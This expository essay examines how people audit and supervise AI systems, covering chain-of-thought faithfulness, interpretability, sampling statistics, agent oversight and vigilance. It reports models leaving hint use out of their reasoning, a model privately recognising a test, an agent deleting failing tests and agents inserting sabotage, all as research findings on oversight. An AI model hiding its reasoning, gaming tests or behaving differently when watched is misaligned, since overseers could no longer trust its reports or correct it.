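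Fluent writing makes the auditor's work harder. Among people, a clear and detailed explanation is a fair sign that the speaker understands the subject. A language model writes clearly whether or not it is right, so the auditor has to distrust a cue she has relied on all her life. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. In another study they cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

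Citations are a poor shortcut for auditors checking a model's claims. Models with web search now rarely invent sources, but *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) reports that a quarter to a half of their citations point to a real source on the right topic that does not support the claim. In a reply with eight citations, two to four may have this problem, and the auditor has to open all eight to find out which.

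An auditor has to turn a legal or ethical standard into something she can test. The EU's AI Act relies on explainability, for example, but as Verma and colleagues point out, the Act specifies no technique for achieving it, and auditors lack standard tools and metrics. A rule for human recruiters can refer to their reasons, because an investigator can ask for those reasons and compare them with the records. To apply the rule to an AI system, somebody has to restate it in terms of the system's inputs and outputs.

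To test whether a hiring tool follows a rule against penalising applicants for having been ill, an auditor could write 200 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one explains a year's gap by medical treatment and the other by travel, and then compare the scores. If harmless rewording typically shifts the difference within a pair by three points, up as often as down, then a three-point difference in one pair could come from wording alone. Over 200 pairs the random shifts mostly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 3/√200, or 0.2 points, in the average. An average difference of three points would then be strong evidence that the tool treats the two explanations differently. But the statistics can't settle whether travel is a fair comparison or how many points amount to a penalty, so the auditor still has to decide both.

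This approach has the advantage of working on systems nobody can explain. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability because an auditor with adequate records and access can assess whether a system meets a standard without knowing how it reaches its outputs.

### What written-out reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text appears to give auditors what they most need, a plain-language account of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

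A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path:

prompt → written reasoning → answer

In an unfaithful case, information passes directly from the prompt to the answer, and the reasoning written in between does not affect the answer. The framework includes three conditions that researchers can test. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. For example, a hiring tool might write that an applicant "lacks management experience" and give a score of 40. If a researcher changes the sentence to "has ample management experience" and the score stays at 40, the sentence was not necessary, even if it looked sensible.

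Young's experiment with hints also checked whether models that switched to the option a hint favoured acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning. Another language model judged this for all 10,276 cases in which a text hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them and left it out in the other 3,115.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
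|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag labels this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The pattern is unhelpful to auditors because the models' reasoning most often mentioned hints that suggested cheating, which a reader would notice anyway, and least often mentioned ordinary social pressure. The rate at which models mentioned hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Neither model size nor reasoning length reliably predicted this rate.

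The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also change when the same transcripts are scored differently. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while the model acting as judge gave 53.9%.

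That last gap arises because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for the option on other grounds. The keyword search counted the mention, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. An auditor reading the same text must make the same decision, usually without a hint-free version to compare it with.

An auditor may not see the reasoning at all. Young also searched the reasoning and the final replies separately for hint-related keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Someone who audits that model from its replies alone would find no sign that the hint had influenced the answer.

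Training can make omissions in a model's reasoning far more common. Young reports that Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting where exploiting hints earned reward. The models learned to exploit the hints, but they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Why auditors read it anyway

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes this case most directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but its experiments suggested that the text might still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR proposes thinking of the text more as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and do tasks that need memory than as the model's account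 of itself.

The hint experiments test choices that take no working out, such as picking option C because a professor favours it, so a model can make them without writing anything down. Breaking into a server takes many steps, each of which depends on the last. If a model can't manage such a task without its scratchpad, the plan has to appear there in some form. On this argument, omission rates for simple hints overstate how much an overseer would miss in the cases that worry her most.

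A chain of thought can also omit part of the model's reasoning without making anything up. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to this incompleteness. A chain of thought that works through the chemistry but never mentions the professor may accurately describe part of how the model reached its answer. It can still give an auditor some help in predicting how the model handles chemistry questions, but it doesn't show her that mentioning a professor can affect the answer.

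In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in monitoring models' chains of thought alongside other safety methods, while conceding that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Later evidence supports the worry about fragility. The scratchpad argument holds only while models need the scratchpad, and they need it less than they did. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI examined how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better before further training were also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect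 but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

Government testers have reached a similar view. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the auditing, monitoring and investigation of AI are likely to change. Seven months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The tests indicated that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

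An auditor can give substantial weight to evidence of misbehavior in a chain of thought, but much less to its absence. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test so that the rest pass, she has found in seconds a problem she might otherwise have missed. If it writes only that it is "tidying the test files", she still has to count the tests. Both kinds of text read equally well, so it takes effort on every page to remember to discount the innocent kind. Traces can also be far too long for anyone to read with that much suspicion.

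### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A chain of thought is one kind of explanation, and research on whether explanations help people began well before language models wrote them. The best-known experiments are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). About 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the calculation, with the amount that each fact added to the price, and others saw only the result.

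Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when the advice was good. They were also less likely to notice and correct the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. People who were busy following the arithmetic may have focused less on the apartment's unusual features.

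These models were far simpler than a neural network, and the explanations were completely accurate. An explanation can therefore be accurate without helping people catch errors. Later experiments tested when explanations do help.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a study in which 731 people found the way out of mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how hard the maze was and how hard the explanation was to check. People relied less on wrong advice when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze themselves. When checking was hard, they tended to skip it and accept the answer. The researchers interpret this as people sensibly weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, so telling people to be more careful may achieve little if checking stays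 just as hard.

Explanations written by language models often take a lot of effort to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

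The maze result suggests why sources and contradictions helped. A reader can spot a contradiction or look up a source without knowing the subject, but a smooth explanation of an unfamiliar topic gives her nothing to check. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer-care system in which an agent calls separate tools to analyse images and search databases, and ties each intermediate step to a named source. A doctor can then check a doubtful step without reconstructing the whole line of reasoning. Someone still has to open the source, because citations often fail to support the claims beside them.

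None of these participants was a professional auditor. Auditors have more time and a stronger motive to check, so they may accept fewer wrong answers than the participants did. But they also read many more explanations, and a small effort for each one adds up over hundreds. Some designers use cognitive forcing, such as making people commit to their own answer before seeing the explanation, but this adds a step and does not make the explanation easier to check.

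### Reading the network's internal activity

If a model's account of itself is incomplete, an auditor might do better to inspect the network directly. This is the aim of interpretability research. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. They carry information about what the network is computing, but a person can't understand it just by reading the numbers.

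Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool at Anthropic that translates activations into sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
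3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction comes close to the original.

A vague description would give the second copy little to work from, so the first copy learns to put useful information into words. The reward is for accurate reconstruction, but it does not directly require the sentences to be true or readable. Even so, the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested.

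Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it took the situation for a test, although nothing it wrote showed this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods before relying on them. If a model behaves well partly because it has detected an audit, its good behaviour may not continue in ordinary use, and an auditor reading its replies and reasoning would have no warning.

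Other tools give a narrower view. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. On a problem with several steps, it can show an intermediate result that the model never writes down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens so that it filters out some spurious readouts, which users of earlier versions had to recognise themselves.

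According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. This proved difficult, and by December 2026 the team was concentrating on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier. The Anthropic team was having more success translating internal activity into text, but did not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

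Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less useful as evidence, Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

Whether these tools lighten an auditor's work is still unclear. In a benchmark by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents looked for the problem in a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the translation tool did better than those without it. The benchmark did not test human auditors, so it does not show how much effort the tool would save them or whether they would trust it too much. An outside auditor also needs access to the model's activations, which a company can refuse.

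A tool that translates a model's activations into text also gives the auditor another fluent account to question. Suppose a model declines to help with a fraud, its chain of thought cites the law, and the translated activations read "this looks like a test scenario". The translation could be wrong, or it could be accurate but the thought it describes had no effect on the refusal. The auditor can check by removing whatever makes the request look like a test and running it again several times to see whether the model still declines.

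## Keeping track of large systems and long records

An auditor can rerun one suspicious request several times with different wording, but she can't do that for every request a system might receive. A popular chatbot gets millions of messages a day, so she has to test a sample and judge how much she can infer from it about the rest. An overseer has a similar problem with an agent's trace, which may be too long to read in full. The problem is harder when several agents run at once.

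### How many cases an auditor has to read

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of every 1,000, and an auditor reads conversations picked at random. Each conversation has a 0.999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that n of them are all harmless is 0.999ⁿ. If p is the failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, 0.999ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 conversations. At four minutes each, reading them takes about 200 hours, which is five 40-hour weeks. Smaller samples miss the problem more often than people may expect:

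| Conversations read | Hours of reading | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 10% |
| 300 | 20 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 200 | 95% |

The 95% figure is approximately 3/p, so a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find, about 2,000 hours or a year of full-time work. By the same rule, an auditor who reads 3,000 conversations and finds them all harmless can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, a rate just under that would still mean almost 1,000 dangerous ones daily.

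The calculation assumes she recognises every failure she reads. If she catches only four in five, she needs about 3,750 conversations, or 250 hours. She also learns little about how common a failure is by finding it. If she finds three in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, so a second sample of the same size would probably not show whether a repair had halved the rate.

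She can save a lot of time by guessing where failures occur. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that teachers and software developers use the same model for very different things, so a single measure across all uses needs careful handling. Suppose all of the chatbot's dangerous advice comes in conversations about drug doses, which make up 2% of the total. Within that 2%, the failure rate is 1 in 20, so reading 59 conversations gives her a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure and takes four hours instead of 200. But if she guesses wrong and reads only conversations about diets, she could read for a year without finding any.

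### Systems with many parts

Few deployed systems consist of a single model. Vadlamani and colleagues describe pipelines that contain several models, collect data, run on shared infrastructure and feed into later decisions. Failures can come from how these parts interact. For example, a hiring system might use one program to extract dates from CVs and another to score applicants. The first leaves a field blank when it can't read a date, and the second treats a blank as zero years of experience. Both programs work as their manuals describe, but an applicant with 15 years of experience and an unusual CV layout is scored as having none.

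To find this fault by reading, the auditor has to remember a detail from one manual while she reads the other. Five components have ten possible pairs, and ten components have 45, so the number of connections she might need to check grows much faster than the system does. Different people may also have access to different evidence. A company's own team can often inspect training data and the model itself, while outside researchers usually see only inputs and outputs. Someone who notices a pattern of unfair rejections may therefore have no access to the setting that causes it. For large audits, software has to select the records within the audit's scope, and if it leaves out relevant ones, careful reading of the rest will not reveal the mistake.

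The system may also change before the auditor has finished. If the vendor updates the chatbot after three of her five weeks, she will have read about 1,800 conversations with the old version. The remaining 1,200 give her only a 70% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations with the new one. She can count the earlier results only if she has good reason to think the update didn't affect what she was testing. Vadlamani and colleagues note that even without an update, the incoming data may shift and users may change their behaviour in response to the system.

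One proposal is to treat an audit as continuous statistical monitoring, which estimates the risk that a system is breaking a defined limit and revises the estimate as evidence comes in. That could spare auditors some reading, but somebody still has to define the limit. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The tool's developer replied that it met another standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. Both sides used the same data, so reading more records would not have settled the argument.

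### What an overseer has to remember

A single trace can also contain a lot of material. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four prompts, so its output would take roughly 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In about 2% of sessions, the agent averaged more than 100 actions per prompt. People who knew their subject well had more to read, with about 3,200 words per prompt compared with about 600 for novices.

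Agents write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for coding agents, against about 5.3 for an adult reader. An hour of continuous output would take six to nine hours to read, although agents often pause to run commands.

An overseer who has to approve one step needn't reread everything before it, but she does need to know how the step fits in. According to Mitchell and colleagues, she has to keep track of the agent's goals, its plan, its current state and its earlier actions, while drawing on information from scattered sources. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, and at step 31 it asks permission to delete the old table. To judge this request, the overseer needs five pieces of information:

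- Goal: move all the records without losing any.
- Plan: copy the records, compare the two tables, switch the website to the new one, then delete the old one.
- Current state: the website already uses the new table.
- Earlier action: the comparison timed out at step 19, and the agent carried on without it.
- Tool results: the old table held 48,213 records at step 12, and the copying program reported 48,210 at step 17.

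No single item is alarming, but together they suggest that the agent is about to delete the only copy of three customers' records.

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. The five pieces of information and the request exceed Cowan's limit. The comparison is rough, because an experienced database engineer may remember "unverified copy" as one item, while a beginner has to remember the timeout and both record counts. The overseer can also scroll back, but only if she suspects that something at step 12 matters, and the request at step 31 gives her no reason to.

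Errors often become visible long after they occur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. In either case, the overseer has to trace the visible error back to its cause. If the log doesn't show which steps used which results, she may not be able to find the cause, however carefully she reads.

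*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites a finding that wordy reasoning traces can impair people's performance and make them worse at judging how well they did. The second effect makes the first harder to correct, because someone who wrongly believes she has followed a trace has no reason to check it again.

The timing of agents' work makes careful reading harder still. According to Anthropic data in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code's median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds. An agent writing continuously can produce over 1,000 words in that time, while a person can read 180. The wait is also too short for the person to do much else. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

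Many organisations limit the load by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. In another comparison the paper cites, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, however, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

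### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers about how they cope with this. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers chose heavy users because they thought that whatever these people found difficult would probably be worse for others. Twelve participants worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

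The researchers first asked participants what oversight meant to them, then what they did before, during and after an agent's run. After three rounds of coding the transcripts, the researchers identified four kinds of oversight work, though they caution that their questions helped shape these categories.

Developers did some of the work before the agent started, by listing things it must never delete or maintaining a file of standing instructions about the project. The researchers call this a priori control. Some developers spent a lot of time on it, while others accepted the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent then did, and they often didn't know how it reasoned or what happened to the data they gave it.

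Developers also drafted plans with the agent, a practice the researchers call co-planning. They split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves. Their main difficulty was deciding how much to spell out, because they couldn't always tell in advance how much guidance the agent needed. One said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." An agent might not infer, as a human colleague would, that a program must also be secure and easy to maintain.

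Few of the developers watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the rest usually just glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Participants talked most about reviewing the finished work. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each correction required another review because the agent might also have changed something else. If an agent writes 400 lines and needs three rounds of corrections, a developer who rereads everything each time reads 1,600 lines to approve 400. Some accepted the extra reviewing for important software. One developer approved every line that went into a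 larger system, while another let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes.

These are developers' own accounts, and nobody measured how many errors they missed. The tasks were also fairly small, and the researchers suspect this is why participants could get by without watching the agent. Tasks have since grown, and a quick glance covers far less of a large one. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They estimated a nearly tenfold rise, in the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

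### When a shortcut is reasonable

Dhanorkar and her colleagues found that developers used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. The researchers regard these as necessary adaptations to the speed and volume of agents' output rather than laziness. A shortcut's safety depends largely on what else would catch a mistake.

Many participants treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. This leaves much less to remember, because a plan may have ten lines when the trace has hundreds. Relying on the plan is reasonable when the agent's permissions keep it close to the plan and its mistakes are easy to undo. The plan would be a poor basis for approving the deletion in the database example, because it included a comparison that the agent never completed.

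Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One participant argued that developers could stop reading the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the software was supposed to do. How safe this is depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 changes contain a fault, and sound changes always pass. Tests that catch 90% of the faults let through 5 faulty changes among 955 passes, or about 0.5%. If the agent wrote the tests and misunderstood the task in the same way both times, they might catch only 40% of the faults and let through 30, or about 3% of passes. Relying on tests is therefore most reasonable when someone else has written or checked them and the agent can't change them, although even good tests check only what their author thought of.

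Participants also skimmed code, change summaries and reasoning for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it's much less useful for finding faults that look normal. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot than deliberate sabotage, but these results are a strong reason not to rely on skimming where a hidden fault could do serious harm.

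The riskiest shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A reviewer who doesn't know the language will struggle to spot code that looks right but is wrong. That risk may be acceptable for an experiment, but someone who knows the language should also review anything important.

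Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. If each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. But if they learned from similar data and tend to fail on the same tasks, both could be wrong on close to 10%, and their agreement would be little evidence that the result is correct.

### How many agents one person can supervise

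Running two agents on the same task at least leaves the developer with only one task to remember. More often, each agent has its own. Robotics researchers studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and others worked out how many robots one person could operate. They called this number the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the operator) + 1

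Suppose a coding agent works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2.5 minutes of a developer's attention. While it works, she can attend to four others like it (10 ÷ 2.5 = 4), so she can oversee five in total.

Her 2.5 minutes might cover reading the agent's message, checking its work and writing a reply. If she also needs a minute to remember what the agent was doing, each visit takes 3.5 minutes. The formula then gives 10 ÷ 3.5 + 1, or about 3.9, so she can fully serve only three agents instead of five.

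Even this is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that all the agents are alike and need attention at regular intervals, so no two ask at once. A developer with five agents would be busy every minute, and a single difficult question would delay the other four.

A late check does more harm when the overseer is on the loop, because an agent that keeps going may spend the extra minutes building on a mistake. How long the agent can be left alone therefore depends on how soon an unnoticed error would become too serious. An agent that can work for 45 minutes without asking for help may still need a check after ten minutes.

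Agents that can safely run for longer won't necessarily increase the number one person can supervise, because longer runs also leave more to review. If a 40-minute run needs 10 minutes of attention instead of 2.5, she can still supervise only five agents. She also couldn't supervise several fast-writing agents if she read everything. At the slower of the two writing speeds that Long and colleagues cite, 10 minutes of continuous output is about 15,000 words and takes over an hour to read, which gives a fan-out of one. In 2.5 minutes she can read about 600 words, or 4% of the output, so she has to rely on summaries, tests or other shortcuts for the rest.

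### People who already run several agents

Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that a growing number of heavy users felt mentally exhausted from trying to supervise several fast-moving streams of work, but gave no count.

Anthropic's data don't show how many people supervise several agents at once. In its sample of Claude Code sessions, testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together made up 5%. Managing agents had no separate figure, so 5% is the upper limit for sampled sessions mainly devoted to it. Anthropic also left out many automated runs and assigned each session a single main activity, so a developer with three ordinary sessions open at once, all writing new code, would count as three sessions of writing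 code and none of orchestration.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several AI coding sessions in parallel. On average, participants estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time on parallel sessions, 48.6% on a single session and 6.1% without AI. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. Most had never run more than eight at once, though one described sending small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

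Developers often started a second session because they were waiting for the first. This fills idle time but removes pauses in which they might have checked what the first agent was doing. One participant who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Although the researchers had recruited experienced people for their skill at this kind of work, participants missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, lost track of which session was working on which feature, and struggled to recover the context after an interruption.

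In a follow-up experiment, 16 developers completed short coding tasks with and without a set of supervision aids, including a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. With the aids, they worked 63% faster, supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment and reported that keeping track took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The aids evidently helped developers more with knowing that an agent had finished than with knowing whether its work was good.

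### Which agent to answer first

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that when one person can't review every decision, oversight partly means choosing which agents to scrutinize. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled one version of this problem mathematically. In their model, several agents each lack a piece of information and share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent can search existing records, get on with other work or ask the person. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

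Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it raises the chance that the information isn't in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the information is there and, if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, after two to 14% and after three to 8%. At some point it becomes better to interrupt the person than to search again.

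That point depends on the other agents too. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent preparing a sales report asks which time zone defines a business day, while another building an online checkout asks whether customers can combine two discounts. Suppose the report is more urgent, but its agent has half an hour of other work to do, while the checkout agent is stuck. The person should probably answer the checkout question first, since the report won't be delayed if its answer comes within the half hour. Wang and colleagues proved that no rule that ranks each agent without regard to the others can always find the best order.

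They also found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, so that it can keep working while the person answers. This saves the agent time but can increase the demand on the person. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

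The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, however many agents are waiting. It also covers only the questions that agents ask. An agent that has misread its task and is confidently doing the wrong thing never joins the queue, so the overseer has to notice the mistake herself.

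## Staying attentive when failures are rare

An overseer who has to notice mistakes without being alerted to them may wait a long time for one. If a coding agent takes 500 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action occurs about every other day. Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the Second World War, mostly with radar operators, simulated cockpits and simple laboratory displays, but few of their studies involve AI.

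### The clock test

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. To imitate their task, he had people watch a clock hand that moved in equal steps and report when it occasionally took a double step. After about half an hour, they missed noticeably more of the double steps. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

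*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed Mackworth's 1948 report. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An organisation that only reminds its overseers to stay alert is relying on the measure that failed in the original experiments.

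People can miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, even before they have had time to tire. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report rows in which one disk was slightly larger. As the share of such rows rose from 2% to 36%, people caught more of them but also reported more that weren't there. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005 with artificial luggage scans. Searchers missed about 7% of the target objects when half the bags contained one, and about 30% when one bag in 100 did.

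### Ability and willingness to flag

When a watcher detects fewer signals, she may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or she may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly for radar, separates these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI, with the system's errors as the signals.

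A hit is a bad action that the overseer flags, and a false alarm is a harmless action that she flags. The two rates give her sensitivity, d′, and her criterion, c:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling bad actions from harmless ones. If c is 0, she has no bias toward or against flagging, and if it is positive, she is reluctant to flag.

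Suppose an overseer flags 90% of bad actions and 10% of harmless ones in her first hour, but 60% and 2% in her third. She now misses four times as many bad actions, which looks like a collapse in her judgement. Yet d′ moves only from 2.56 to 2.31, while c moves from 0 to 0.90. She can still tell the actions apart almost as well as before, and has mainly become reluctant to flag. If she had lost the ability instead, the same 60% of hits would have come with many more false alarms:

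| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Third hour, more reluctant | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Third hour, if ability had fallen instead | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

Better evidence on the screen might help an overseer who can't tell which actions to flag. It would do less for one who suspects a problem but doesn't report it, perhaps because her last ten flags led to nothing.

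Reluctance isn't always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it comes to

(harmless actions ÷ bad actions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The overseer should flag an action when the evidence is enough times likelier to come from a bad action than from a harmless one. That threshold is the number of harmless actions per bad one, divided by how many times more harm a miss does than a false alarm. Her threshold in the third hour works out at about 8. If one action in 1,000 is bad, there are 999 harmless actions for each bad one, so a threshold of 8 is right if a miss does about 125 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes two minutes, such a miss would take about four hours to repair. Deleting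 a customer database could do much more harm than that, so when overseeing an agent that could do so, she now requires far too much evidence before flagging an action.

An overall accuracy score would not reveal the change in an overseer's threshold for flagging actions. When one action in 1,000 is bad, an overseer who approves everything is 99.9% accurate. When bad and harmless actions are equally common, an overseer who flags too readily, catching 95% of bad actions but also flagging 20% of harmless ones, is 87.5% accurate. An overseer who flags too seldom, catching 80% of bad actions and flagging 5% of harmless ones, has the same score. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI-assisted decisions for concentrating on accuracy and agreement with the AI, since neither shows whether a design has shifted people's thresholds.

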